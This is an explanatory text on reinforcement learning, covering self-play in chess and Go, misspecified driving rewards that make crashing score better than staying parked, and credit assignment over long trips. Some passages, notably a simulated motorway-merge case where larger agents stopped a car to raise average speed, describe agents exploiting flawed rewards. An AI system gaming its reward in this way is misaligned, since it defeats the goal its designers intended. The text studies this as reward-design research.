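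In chess, Braun trained a program from random weights in 2.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors, using 3.25 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, and about 1,660 to 1,720 with no search. The rating comes from matches against a version of Stockfish 13 whose search was limited, so it isn't directly comparable with AlphaZero's. The program needed fewer games than AlphaZero, but Braun estimates that the run involved 100 billion simulations, or about 31,000 for every finished game.

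### How much one result can teach

Information theory measures how much a result can tell an agent. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in learning whether it succeeded is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For an even match, $p$ is 0.5 and $H$ is exactly 1 bit. For a task that the agent manages once in 1,000 tries,

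$$H(0.001) = 0.001 \times 9.97 + 0.999 \times 0.00144 \approx 0.0114$$

Nearly every try fails, as expected, so it takes about 88 tries to get as much information as one evenly matched game provides.

| Chance of success | Bits per try | Tries per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

An agent learns little from the results of its games if it nearly always wins or nearly always loses. When a chess beginner plays Stockfish, for example, both players learn almost nothing from the results.

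In self-play, the agent always has an evenly matched opponent, and no one has to find one. In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far played both sides of every training game. A newer network replaced it only after winning more than 55 per cent of 400 test games. The new network then played both sides, so any improvement reached both players at once. The only built-in imbalance is that Black moves first, and Go compensates by giving White extra points, usually 7.5 under Chinese rules.

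The games also get harder as the players improve. After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. *Learning to Play* calls this a natural curriculum, with examples ordered from easy to hard. Silver and colleagues did not see the program cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned, though some earlier researchers had warned that self-play could cause either problem.

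A chess game can end in a win, a loss or a draw, so its result could carry up to 1.58 bits of information if all three were equally likely. Strong players draw so often that their results carry less. If the 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish reflect the true odds, each of those results carried about 0.86 bits. If perfect play leads to a draw, as many people believe, two perfect players would always draw and learn nothing from their results.

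The bit count is an upper limit on what an agent can learn from a result, and the agent may learn much less. A match between two players who move at random is also even, so its result carries one bit, but most of that bit reflects luck. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which applies the same calculation to language models, also notes that some bits are worth more than others, because knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while many facts are not. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has kept working on language models even though such arguments suggest that it should be extremely inefficient. So the calculation is more useful for comparing an even match with a hopeless one than for predicting how long training will take.

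Little of AlphaGo Zero's skill could have come from the game results alone. At 1 bit each, the results of 4.9 million games would fit in a file of about 0.6 megabytes. The search added far more training data by working out the consequences of rules the program already had.

### What a car on a public road lacks

AlphaZero uses the rules of a board game to identify the winner and to work out exactly what follows from each move in its search. Driving has no equivalent rules. Traffic law does not define a good drive, and no formula gives the position of a cyclist three seconds from now. Predicting traffic may be easier than defining a good drive. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns without being given the rules of the game, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A driving agent could likewise learn to predict traffic and search through its predictions,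 although errors in them would make the search less reliable. The agent would still need another way to learn which outcomes people prefer.

Like an Atari agent, a board-game program can lose millions of games and use up nothing but computing time. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a 10 km trip lasting 600 seconds, the car would have driven 49 million km, which would take one car 93 years without a break. It would also have begun by steering at random. A board game can also restart from the middle, but nobody can return a real junction to how it was two seconds before a near miss. About half of the games in Braun's training run began from saved positions with promising alternatives left to explore, so the program could practise difficult moments without replaying the moves before them.

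The difficulty of driving doesn't adjust to the learner's skill either. A beginner that runs out of time on every trip gets −1,800 each time, so the score can't show which actions were better. Trainers can start with an empty car park and add traffic later, but they have to judge when the agent is ready. Copies of a driving agent can share the roads in a simulator, but drivers usually aren't opponents, and one car can have a good trip without another having a bad one.

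Finally, both players in a board game see the entire position, and nothing can happen that the rules do not allow for. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly suited to games of this kind, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. A driver has to allow for hidden and unexpected hazards, such as a child behind a parked van or a mattress that falls off a lorry. A drive also affects people outside the car, such as a pedestrian who jumps back from the kerb or a driver behind who has to brake hard, and the car's arrival time may be the same whether or not it frightened them.

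## What travel time leaves out of good driving

People judge a drive by much more than how long it takes. If the reward is −1 per second, a car that runs a red light and passes too close to two cyclists on a ten-minute trip gets a return of −600, the same as a car that stops at the light and gives the cyclists room on a trip of the same length. Travel time is therefore a misspecified reward, and how badly it distorts the agent's driving depends largely on how the designer scores a crash.

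### What people want from a drive

Knox and colleagues list eight things that matter in a drive: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on the world outside the car. These effects include pollution and harm to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. Travel time measures only time and, in part, progress, since a car that makes no progress has a travel time of the full 1,800 seconds.

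The other items are harder to measure than time.

| What people want | What a designer could measure | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | collisions, weighted by speed | near misses |
| Respect for the law | a penalty for each violation | differences between places, and sensible exceptions |
| Comfort | acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | fear when the car brakes late but safely |
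| Low cost | fuel and wear | costs that fall on other people |
| Little harm to others | delay and pollution | a pedestrian's fright |
| Prompt arrival | seconds from start to finish | how urgent the trip is |

Even collisions, which look easy to count, take some judgement to penalise. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that a fixed penalty treats a bump at walking pace like a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. Some designers instead base the penalty on the speed at impact. In one reward it is $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$, with $v$ in metres per second, so the penalty is 1,500 for a crash at 1 m/s and 100,500 for a crash at 10 m/s. With either kind of penalty, a car that misses a cyclist by five centimetres still gets the same score as one that leaves two metres.

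Comfort is no easier to measure. The industry standard measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine, and the result depends on the passenger's age and height and on the length of the ride. A taxi's passengers change throughout the day, and sometimes it has none. Designers usually penalise hard acceleration or jerk, but a passenger can also be afraid during a smooth ride, for example just before the car brakes late, when the passenger can't tell whether it has detected the queue ahead. Asking passengers to rate each trip would capture some of this discomfort, but Knox and colleagues warn that such ratings are biased and suggest that whether people use the service again may be more informative.

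The people affected also want different things. Knox and colleagues count passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. A car that cuts through a side street helps a passenger in a hurry but leaves the families who live there worse off. The right balance may also vary by region, with local driving habits. A designer could write a separate reward for each region or include the region in what the agent observes, but someone still has to decide how much each person's interests count.

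Leaving an item out of the reward gives it a weight of zero, so an agent that maximises the return will give up any amount of it to save a tenth of a second. If the reward depends only on travel time, the agent gains from braking as late and cornering as hard as the car can manage.

Combining seconds, litres of fuel and injuries into one number requires exchange rates between them. Knox and colleagues suggest money as the common unit, and found that many items already have a price. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure meant for valuing small reductions in the risk of death across many people. If an hour of travel is assumed, for illustration, to be worth $20, then $11.6 million equals 580,000 hours. At −1 point per second, the penalty for a death would be about 2.1 billion points. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving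 agent trained on a reward in money, and some of the prices would be open to dispute.

### Crashing can beat arriving

In the running example, the car gets −1 per second for up to 1,800 seconds, and the designer has to choose a rule for crashes. Three possible rules give very different returns:

| Outcome | Crash ends the episode | Crash makes the return −1,800 | Crash ends the episode and costs 10,000 |
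|---|---|---|---|
| Crash after 60 seconds | −60 | −1,800 | −10,060 |
| Crash halfway, after 300 seconds | −300 | −1,800 | −10,300 |
| Arrive after 600 seconds | −600 | −600 | −600 |
| Stay parked | −1,800 | −1,800 | −1,800 |

Under the first rule, crashing after a minute is penalized only a tenth as much as arriving. As with CoastRunners, more training would only reinforce the wrong behavior, which here is crashing early.

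If every crash has a return of −1,800, arriving again has the highest return. But a crash then has the same return as never leaving, so a car that arrives once in a hundred attempts and crashes on the other 99 has a higher expected return than a parked car.

The rule also makes small savings of time worth large risks. Suppose a shortcut saves 60 seconds but brings a probability $q$ of crashing, while the normal route is perfectly safe. The shortcut has the higher expected return if

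$$-540(1-q) - 1800q > -600$$

which simplifies to $60 > 1260q$, so $q$ can be anything up to about 4.8 per cent. An agent that maximised this return would accept nearly one crash in every 21 trips to arrive a minute earlier. The reward ranks the three basic outcomes in a tolerable order but is still wrong about how much risk a minute is worth.

### How large a crash penalty has to be

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty $C$ whenever the car crashes. To see whether a given $C$ is large enough, Knox and colleagues compare staying parked with setting out on a trip that ends either in arrival or in a crash halfway. They calculate the chance of arrival at which the two choices have the same expected return. Below that chance, staying parked has the higher expected return.

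If $p$ is the chance of arriving, the choices are equal when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

In the running example, staying parked returns −1,800, arriving returns −600, and crashing halfway returns $-300 - C$. Putting these in gives

$$-1800 = -600p + (1-p)(-300 - C)$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{C - 1500}{C - 300}$$

For a penalty of 10,000, $p$ is about 0.876, so setting out has a higher expected return than staying parked if the car crashes on fewer than 12.4 per cent of its trips.

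Crash rates are easier to compare with human driving as distances. At the balance point, the car makes $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and it drives half a trip before the crash itself. Since a full trip is 10 km,

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{C - 1500}{1200} + 0.5\right) \times 10$$

| Crash penalty $C$ | Crash risk per trip at the balance point | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
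| 2,700 | 50% | 15 km |
| 10,000 | 12.4% | 76 km |
| 240,900 | 0.5% | 2,000 km |
| 120 million | 0.001% | 1 million km |

The reward counts seconds of travel, so a 10-minute trip scores −600, and a penalty of 10,000 makes a crash only as bad as 2 hours and 47 minutes of extra travel. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be about 120 million, which is equivalent to 3.8 years of extra travel.

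The formula only works for penalties above 1,500, because below that a crash halfway has a higher return than staying parked. The same limit applies if a fallen tree blocks the road at the halfway point. A car that waits there until time runs out gets a return of −1,800. Driving into the tree returns $-300 - C$, which is higher for any $C$ under 1,500. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same failure in published driving rewards, where the accumulated penalty for waiting can exceed the penalty for a collision.

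The time limit also matters. Raising it from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds doubles the penalty for staying parked and, with $C$ still at 10,000, lowers the balance point from 76 km per crash to 27 km. If staying parked had no penalty, it would score higher than even a perfect trip, because every trip has a negative return. The designer would then have to add a positive reward for arriving.

The comparison with a parked car only sets a minimum standard. A car that already drives well has to choose between ways of driving, such as whether to take the shortcut. If a crash on the shortcut also happens halfway, a car with a crash penalty of 10,000 would accept a crash risk of up to about 0.6 per cent, or one crash in 162 trips, to save the minute. With a penalty of 120 million, it would accept up to one crash in two million trips.

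### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Published driving rewards are more elaborate than travel time, and their designers know that crashes matter. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers to evaluate the rewards they used. The 19 were every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and some from specialist driving venues. They arbitrarily chose 10 for close study and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers.

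They tested the rewards with eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Problem to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | rewards for a style of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 included such rewards; 2 more were arguable |
| Wrong preference order | a worse drive has the higher return | 7 of 9 |
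| Wrong risk tolerance | the balance point allows too many crashes | all 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | trained agents collect reward by unwanted behaviour | no blatant cases, one milder one |
| Missing attributes | the reward omits something people want | all 10 |
| Redundant attributes | the reward counts the same result twice | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | the designer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well | all 8 whose designers described their process |
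| Incomplete description | the paper omits part of the task, such as when episodes end | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues could check preference order and risk tolerance for only nine of the ten papers, because cars could not collide in the tenth paper's task. For each of the nine, they calculated the return for staying parked, for arriving, and for driving well until a crash halfway. They assumed that everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

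Four examples, with a fifth reward from a drive through a crowd, show how this happens:

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, urban driving (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Road junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, crowds (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress. In the form that Knox and colleagues analysed, it subtracts 0.00002 points for a crash that completely wrecks the car, the same as for losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The CIRL reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h to the score ten times a second. At 60 km/h, the car regains the 100 points in a fifth of a second.

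Only the junction reward and LeTS-Drive's crowd reward ranked the parked car above the crash. At the balance point, the junction reward allows one crash every 0.11 km and LeTS-Drive's allows one every 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues give a crash return of −516 for LeTS-Drive, but it leaves out the effect of speed. The figure of −2,342 includes that effect and matches their final result.)

Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with the crash rate of a drunk teenage driver. They took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much alcohol above the legal limit raises the risk. The result is about one crash every 2,000 km. None of the rewards required a car to be safer than this before favouring driving over staying parked. Even LeTS-Drive's reward would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often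 as the teenager. In the 10 km example, a penalty of about 240,900 would require a car to match the teenager's crash rate.

All nine rewards still gave the highest return for arriving safely. A car that could always arrive would have no reason to crash, because crashing would lose it the reward for the rest of the trip. The faults matter when the car might not arrive, which is true of every beginner and sometimes of a good driver in heavy snow. Travel time with no crash penalty is worse than any of the nine, since even an expert driver gets a higher return by crashing.

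Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and route lengths, using 1 km when they couldn't work out the length. They invited readers to try other assumptions but expected the broad result to stay the same. One of the seven rewards that ranked a crash above parking came from a racing game, which they said nobody should judge by road-safety standards. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

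The comparison in kilometres is also rough because the junction task covers only about 20 metres, which are far more dangerous than an average stretch of road. But the crash rates are high per attempt too. The junction reward favours setting out even when the chance of a crash is as high as 16.5 per cent, or about one in six crossings, and LeTS-Drive's reward favours it at up to about one crash in 26 trips.

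The last three checks help explain how such rewards get published. All eight teams that described their process chose some reward terms, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until they liked the result. This catches obvious faults, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no car driving in circles to collect points. But it doesn't test the reward in situations the agent never met during the adjustments, or with an agent that trains for longer. It also tends to favour the learning algorithm the team used while adjusting the reward.

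### Will a heavy penalty teach the car to stay parked?

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A car that is just starting to learn crashes often, so a heavy penalty can teach it that the best policy is not to move, and then it never learns to drive.

In the running example, suppose that a beginner crashes halfway on half of its trips. With a penalty of 10,000, its expected return from driving is

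$$0.5 \times (-600) + 0.5 \times (-10300) = -5450$$

A beginner that stays parked gets −1,800, so parking is the right choice for a driver this bad. With a penalty of 2,000, its expected return from driving is −1,450, so it does better by continuing to practise.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a low penalty in the final reward. The highest crash penalty at which an agent will keep driving depends on how well it already drives. The beginner will drive only if the penalty is below 2,700, but an agent that arrives on 99 per cent of its trips will keep driving with any penalty up to 120,300. A penalty chosen for the beginner is therefore far too lenient for the improved driver, since people's view of how bad a crash is hasn't changed.

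Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and gradually raising it to its proper value during training. The low penalty is then only a temporary aid to learning, and the final reward still reflects what people want. They offered this as a proposal and left it to later research to show that agents can learn well from a reward that passes their checks.

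A low penalty can be a sensible way to get a simulated car moving but a poor description of good driving. Problems arise when the designer uses the same number for both purposes and never changes it. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping rewards distinguished the parts of its reward that described the goal from those intended to help the agent learn.

### Driving rewards since the survey

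Later reviews found many of the same problems. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms of published rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Nine of the papers they reviewed omitted comfort. The rewards consistently left out fuel efficiency and other costs, and none adapted to the driving context, such as the region or the weather. Most added up their terms, which gives a designer no way to put safety ahead of progress when the two conflict.

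Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for checking a driving reward other than the eight checks, which they considered hard to apply by hand to complex traffic. Their review includes several papers that Knox and colleagues had examined, so it is not an independent test of whether newer rewards are better. Abouelazm and colleagues also didn't calculate returns, so their review has no newer figure to compare with 7 out of 9.

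*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers about 100 papers, lists collision penalties, speed control and distance from the centre of the lane among the most common reward terms. So designers nearly always include safety in some form, but a collision penalty can be too small to have much effect.

Some recent crash penalties are still small compared with the reward for arriving. The following table gives three examples, counting only the rewards for arriving and crashing, with 0 for staying parked. The balance point is $p = C/(R + C)$, where $R$ is the reward for arriving and $C$ is the crash penalty.

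| Paper | Arrival | Crash | Driving beats parking if the car arrives on more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) | +10 | −5 | 33% of trips |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) | +100 | −50 | 33% of trips |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) | +25 | −10 for a vehicle, −15 for a pedestrian or cyclist | 29% or 38% of trips |

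By this calculation, all three rewards favour setting out even if most trips end in a crash. The complete rewards also have terms for speed, progress and the like, which would change the percentages. A designer can also limit risk outside the reward, for example by capping the expected number of collisions. Rewards of the kind Knox and colleagues criticised were still appearing in 2025, though three papers are too few to show whether they are typical.

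Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) respond to this criticism in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. They argue that reward design still gets too little attention, and they wrote a reward meant to stop the car from choosing to crash rather than wait. It penalises the car for getting dangerously close to other vehicles, with a safe distance that depends partly on how fast they are moving. The penalty for a crash increases with speed, and there is none for running out of time, so the car isn't penalised for lateness if it waits at a junction.

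Abouelazm and colleagues tested the reward at simulated junctions without traffic lights. It reduced collisions by an average of 21 per cent compared with other rewards. The cars also made more progress along their routes, so they weren't simply driving more timidly. But the largest crash penalty is only as big as the largest reward for arriving. If those were the only two terms, any car that arrived on more than half of its trips would earn more by driving than by staying parked. The researchers also gave progress substantial weight, because they expected an agent with too little reason to move would learn to stand still.

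### When average speed replaces commute time

A measure can also go wrong when it is almost identical in appearance to the goal. In 2022, researchers simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road. A model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a learning agent controlled the acceleration of a car that had to merge. The researchers wanted a short average commute but rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars.

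Faster traffic normally means shorter journeys. Agents with small neural networks merged onto the motorway as intended, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down to let it in, and there were enough of them to raise the average speed despite the stopped car. The stopped car never finished its journey, so the average commute became longer.

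The two averages can favour different outcomes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 cars must cover 3 km. If the last car merges, all 20 travel at 27 metres per second and take 111 seconds. If it stops on the slip road, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds, but it is still there when the simulation ends after 1,000 seconds.

| | Average speed | Average time |
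|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 27 m/s | 111 s |
| The car stops | 28.5 m/s | 145 s |

A stopped car's speed stays at zero however long it waits, but its travel time keeps growing. Average speed therefore limits how much one stranded driver can count against everyone else's gain.

The researchers made agents more capable on a range of tasks in several ways, including larger networks, longer training and finer control over actions. More capable agents often earned more of the reward they were trained on but did worse on the true objective. In some cases, agents past a certain level of ability suddenly switched to a different kind of behaviour, and their performance on the true objective dropped sharply. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks on the slip road would have seen cars merging normally and had little reason to think the reward was flawed.

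## Why travel time alone is slow to learn from

Even if a car's passengers cared only about arriving early, a reward of −1 per second would teach steering very slowly. An untrained agent almost never arrives, so nearly all its trips get the same return. When it does arrive, the only feedback on about 6,000 commands is one total, and red lights change that total far more than any single turn of the wheel.

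The calculations below use the crash rule under which a trip that leaves the road ends at once with a return of −1,800.

### Arriving for the first time

Suppose that untrained steering keeps the car on the road with probability 0.99 in each second, whatever happened in the seconds before. The chance of staying on the road for a whole 600-second trip is

$$0.99^{600} \approx 0.0024$$

or about once in 416 tries. If the probability is 0.95 per second, the car completes the trip about 4 times in $10^{14}$ tries.

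| Chance of staying on the road each second | Completes 60 seconds | Completes 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.6% | 1 in 23 trillion |
| 0.98 | 30% | 1 in 184,000 |
| 0.99 | 55% | 1 in 416 |
| 0.999 | 94% | 55% |
| 0.9999 | 99.4% | 94% |

At 0.99, the average attempt lasts about 100 seconds, and the first arrival takes an average of about 11.5 hours of driving. A simulator can easily run that much driving. At 0.95, the average attempt lasts 20 seconds, and the first arrival takes an average of about 15 million years of driving.

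Until the car first reaches its destination, every trip has a return of −1,800. A car that stays on the road for 599 seconds gets the same return as one that goes into a ditch after two, so practice helps no more than it does in Montezuma's Revenge.

The car also has to find its way. If the route has five junctions with three exits each, an agent that picks exits at random takes all the right ones once in 243 tries. Even with a 0.99 chance of getting through each second of driving, it would arrive only once in about 101,000 tries. A route planner can remove this problem by telling the agent where to turn. Shorter trips help with the rest, because the chance of success falls exponentially with trip length. With a 0.95 chance per second, the car completes a one-minute trip about once in 22 tries.

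The *mountain-car problem*, from Andrew Moore's 1990 PhD thesis, is a small version of the same difficulty. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill to the goal. The car has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum. The agent observes the car's position and velocity, and it can drive left, drive right or leave the engine off. In the standard version, it gets −1 at every step until it reaches the top, so its total reward is minus the travel time. The agent learns nothing about where the goal is until it first gets there.

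The penalty can still help a little before then. Under the Q-learning rule, with all estimates starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for an action that brings −1 drops to −0.1. Actions the agent hasn't tried still have an estimate of 0, so it tries them next. In the mountain car, two numbers describe the whole situation, so trying these actions can eventually get the car to the top. A road car's camera can produce far too many different images for this to work in the same way.

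### One total for 6,000 commands

Once the car starts to arrive, the agent has to work out which commands made a trip fast or slow. Many agents do this with a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly. The policy gives each action $a$ in situation $s$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's internal numbers. After a trip of $T$ commands, the basic estimate of how to change those numbers is

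$$\hat g = (G - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the change in $\theta$ that would make one of the chosen actions more likely. $G$ is the return of the trip and $b$ is the policy's average return. If a trip is faster than usual, the agent makes every action it took more likely, including the bad ones, and if the trip is slower, it makes them all less likely. The mistakes cancel out over many trips, but this takes longer when the trips are long.

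A simplified example shows why. At each command, the agent nudges the wheel left or right with equal probability. One of the two nudges saves $e$ seconds and the other costs $e$ seconds, and nothing else affects the trip. Let $x_t$ be +1 if command $t$ was the better nudge and −1 if it was the worse one. Then $G - b$ is $e$ times the sum of all the $x$ values. If each command has its own adjustable number that sets the odds of the better nudge, the gradient for that number is $x_t/2$, and the estimate for command $t$ is

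$$\hat g_t = \frac{e}{2} + \frac{e}{2}\sum_{s \neq t} x_s x_t$$

The $e/2$ at the front is the correct answer. The sum contains the effects of the other $T-1$ commands, which have nothing to do with command $t$. Each of them averages zero over many trips but adds $e^2/4$ to the variance, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{(T-1)\,e^2}{4}$$

The variance therefore grows in proportion to the length of the trip, while the value the agent is trying to estimate stays at $e/2$. With 6,000 commands, the typical error is 77 times as large as that value. Averaging over many trips reduces the error, but the agent needs about 6,000 trips to bring it down to the same size as the value. If the agent got a separate reward for the time each command saved, one trip would be enough.

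The example exaggerates the problem by assuming that the agent must learn every command separately. If one number, such as how strongly the car steers back towards its lane, controlled all 6,000 nudges, each trip would test that number 6,000 times. The typical error after one trip would then be only about 1.4 times the right answer, however long the trip was. Real steering is between these cases, because what the agent learns in one bend helps in similar bends but not everywhere.

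The reward of −0.1 after each command doesn't help, because it is the same for good and bad commands. The agent can ignore the rewards that came before a command, since the command can't have caused them, and judge the command by how long the rest of the trip takes. That removes the noise from earlier commands, but the time after the first command still depends on the 5,999 commands that follow it.

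Feedback arrives sooner if the agent learns to predict the remaining time. Suppose it predicts 300 seconds and, one second later, predicts 300.4 instead of 299. Its driving in that second has added about 1.4 seconds to the trip. But the agent has to learn these predictions from complete trips, and to compare single commands it may need them to be accurate to hundredths of a second. The simplest form of Q-learning also carries the effect of an arrival back by only one decision per trip. Researchers working on the mountain car avoided this with *eligibility traces*, which use one reward to update the estimates for many earlier situations at once.

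Discounting reduces the noise from distant events, but it can also remove the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per command and $n$ commands left, the discounted return is

$$-10\,(1 - 0.99^{n})$$

| Time left | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | −6.34 |
| 30 seconds | −9.51 |
| 100 seconds | −9.9996 |
| 600 seconds | −10.0000 |

At the start of a ten-minute trip, saving a minute changes this return by less than a billionth of a billionth of a point. With a discount factor of 0.9999, saving one second raises it by about 0.55 points, but the return then again includes the noise from everything that happens later in the trip.

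### Red lights and other luck

Suppose that a better line through the bends saves half a second per trip, while traffic and lights make trip times vary with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The number of trips that each of two policies must drive to reveal the difference is roughly

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{60}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 226{,}000$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real. At ten minutes each, the trips take about 37,700 hours per policy, or more than four years of non-stop driving.

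| Time saved per trip | Trips per policy | Hours per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 565 | 94 |
| 5 seconds | 2,260 | 377 |
| 1 second | 56,500 | 9,400 |
| 0.5 seconds | 226,000 | 37,700 |

A change in steering that saves half as much time takes four times as many trips to detect. A beginner who loses ten seconds by wandering across the lane can find that out fairly soon, but learning slows as the driver improves because only small savings are left to find.

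A simulator can remove much of this luck by giving both policies the same lights and traffic, which nobody can do with a real rush hour. If the difference between matched trips varies by only 5 seconds, about 785 trips per policy are enough to detect the half-second gain.

These figures show the size of the noise, but they don't predict training time. A learning algorithm doesn't need a statistically significant result before each adjustment, and it can combine weak evidence about many commands from the same trip.

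Luck also affects training. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, with the same settings and a reward based on the pendulum's angle at every moment. Seven runs worked and three failed. His explanation is that an agent learns from data it collects itself, so one that happens to find good actions early improves much faster, while one that doesn't may stop improving. Researchers therefore have to repeat the whole training several times to find out whether a new reward helps.

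### When random actions are a good enough guide

Some late rewards, such as the result of a Go game, are easier to learn from than travel time. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a measure that separates easy tasks from hard ones. In the worst case, only one sequence of actions brings any reward. With $A$ possible actions at each of $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ sequences, and the agent may have to try nearly all of them.

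Most tasks are easier than that. Laidlaw and colleagues asked how many steps ahead an agent has to plan carefully before it can leave the rest of the episode to chance. Their algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions and then finishes the episode with random actions, repeating this $m$ times for each sequence. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, moves on one step and starts again. In total this takes

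$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

steps. The *effective horizon* is the smallest $H$ at which the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time. A task with a thousand steps can have an effective horizon of five, and it is then far easier than its length suggests.

In small examples from Laidlaw and colleagues, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode if only one sequence of actions earns a reward. If every correct action earns 1 point, the effective horizon is short and hardly depends on the length of the episode. It stays just as short if the agent gets all those points at the end, because a good first action raises the final total by at least a point on average, even when random actions follow it. So delay alone doesn't make a task hard. The agent can learn from a late reward as long as better actions now lead to noticeably better results when the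 rest of the episode is played poorly.

The test of this idea covered 155 tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from a set of video games called Procgen and 33 small grid mazes. For each task, a program listed every possible situation, sometimes tens of millions of them, which made it possible to calculate the best policy exactly. In 104 of the tasks, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that gave the best average result if every later action was random. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, solved 80 of those 104 tasks and only 15 of the other 51.

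The effective horizon also predicted how much practice the algorithms needed. Its rank correlation with practice was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, the Atari agent, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. For the worst-case formula, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.15. In the first 50 steps of Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Both algorithms solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst case would take about $10^{25}$.

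For a rough idea of what this means for a car, suppose that it picks one of nine steering positions each second and that a single wrong choice ruins the trip. If random steering would otherwise arrive with probability $p$, the agent needs about $1/p$ tries of each choice to find the right one. Ignoring smaller terms, the effective horizon is

$$H \approx 1 + \log_9 (1/p)$$

which is 3.7 if random steering holds the road with probability 0.99 per second, and 15 if the probability is 0.95. The reward and the delay are the same in both cases, but the second needs about 56 billion times as much practice. Drivers can correct most steering errors, so the effect of a single choice is usually smaller and harder to detect than this, which would raise both figures.

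The measure has limits that matter for driving. The 155 tasks had no randomness, a fixed list of actions and at most 200 steps, while driving involves unpredictable traffic, a steering wheel that can turn by any amount and thousands of steps. The measure also doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same 155 tasks unpredictable by giving the game a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action. More than half of the tasks still had the useful property, at least approximately. They also wrote a new algorithm that explores only by random actions, plans at most five steps ahead and uses a neural network to recognise similar situations. It solved 69 tasks, while DQN solved 76 and PPO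 solved 96. It solved no task that both DQN and PPO had failed. This suggests that random actions reveal a lot in many of the tasks where standard algorithms succeed. Neither paper tested driving, so they don't show how long the effective horizon of a real trip is.

### A simulated car in 2017

In an early comparison in the CARLA simulator, an agent was slow to learn to drive even with a much more informative reward than travel time. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained one agent by reinforcement learning and another by imitation, which means copying the actions in recorded drives. A route planner gave both agents turn-by-turn directions.

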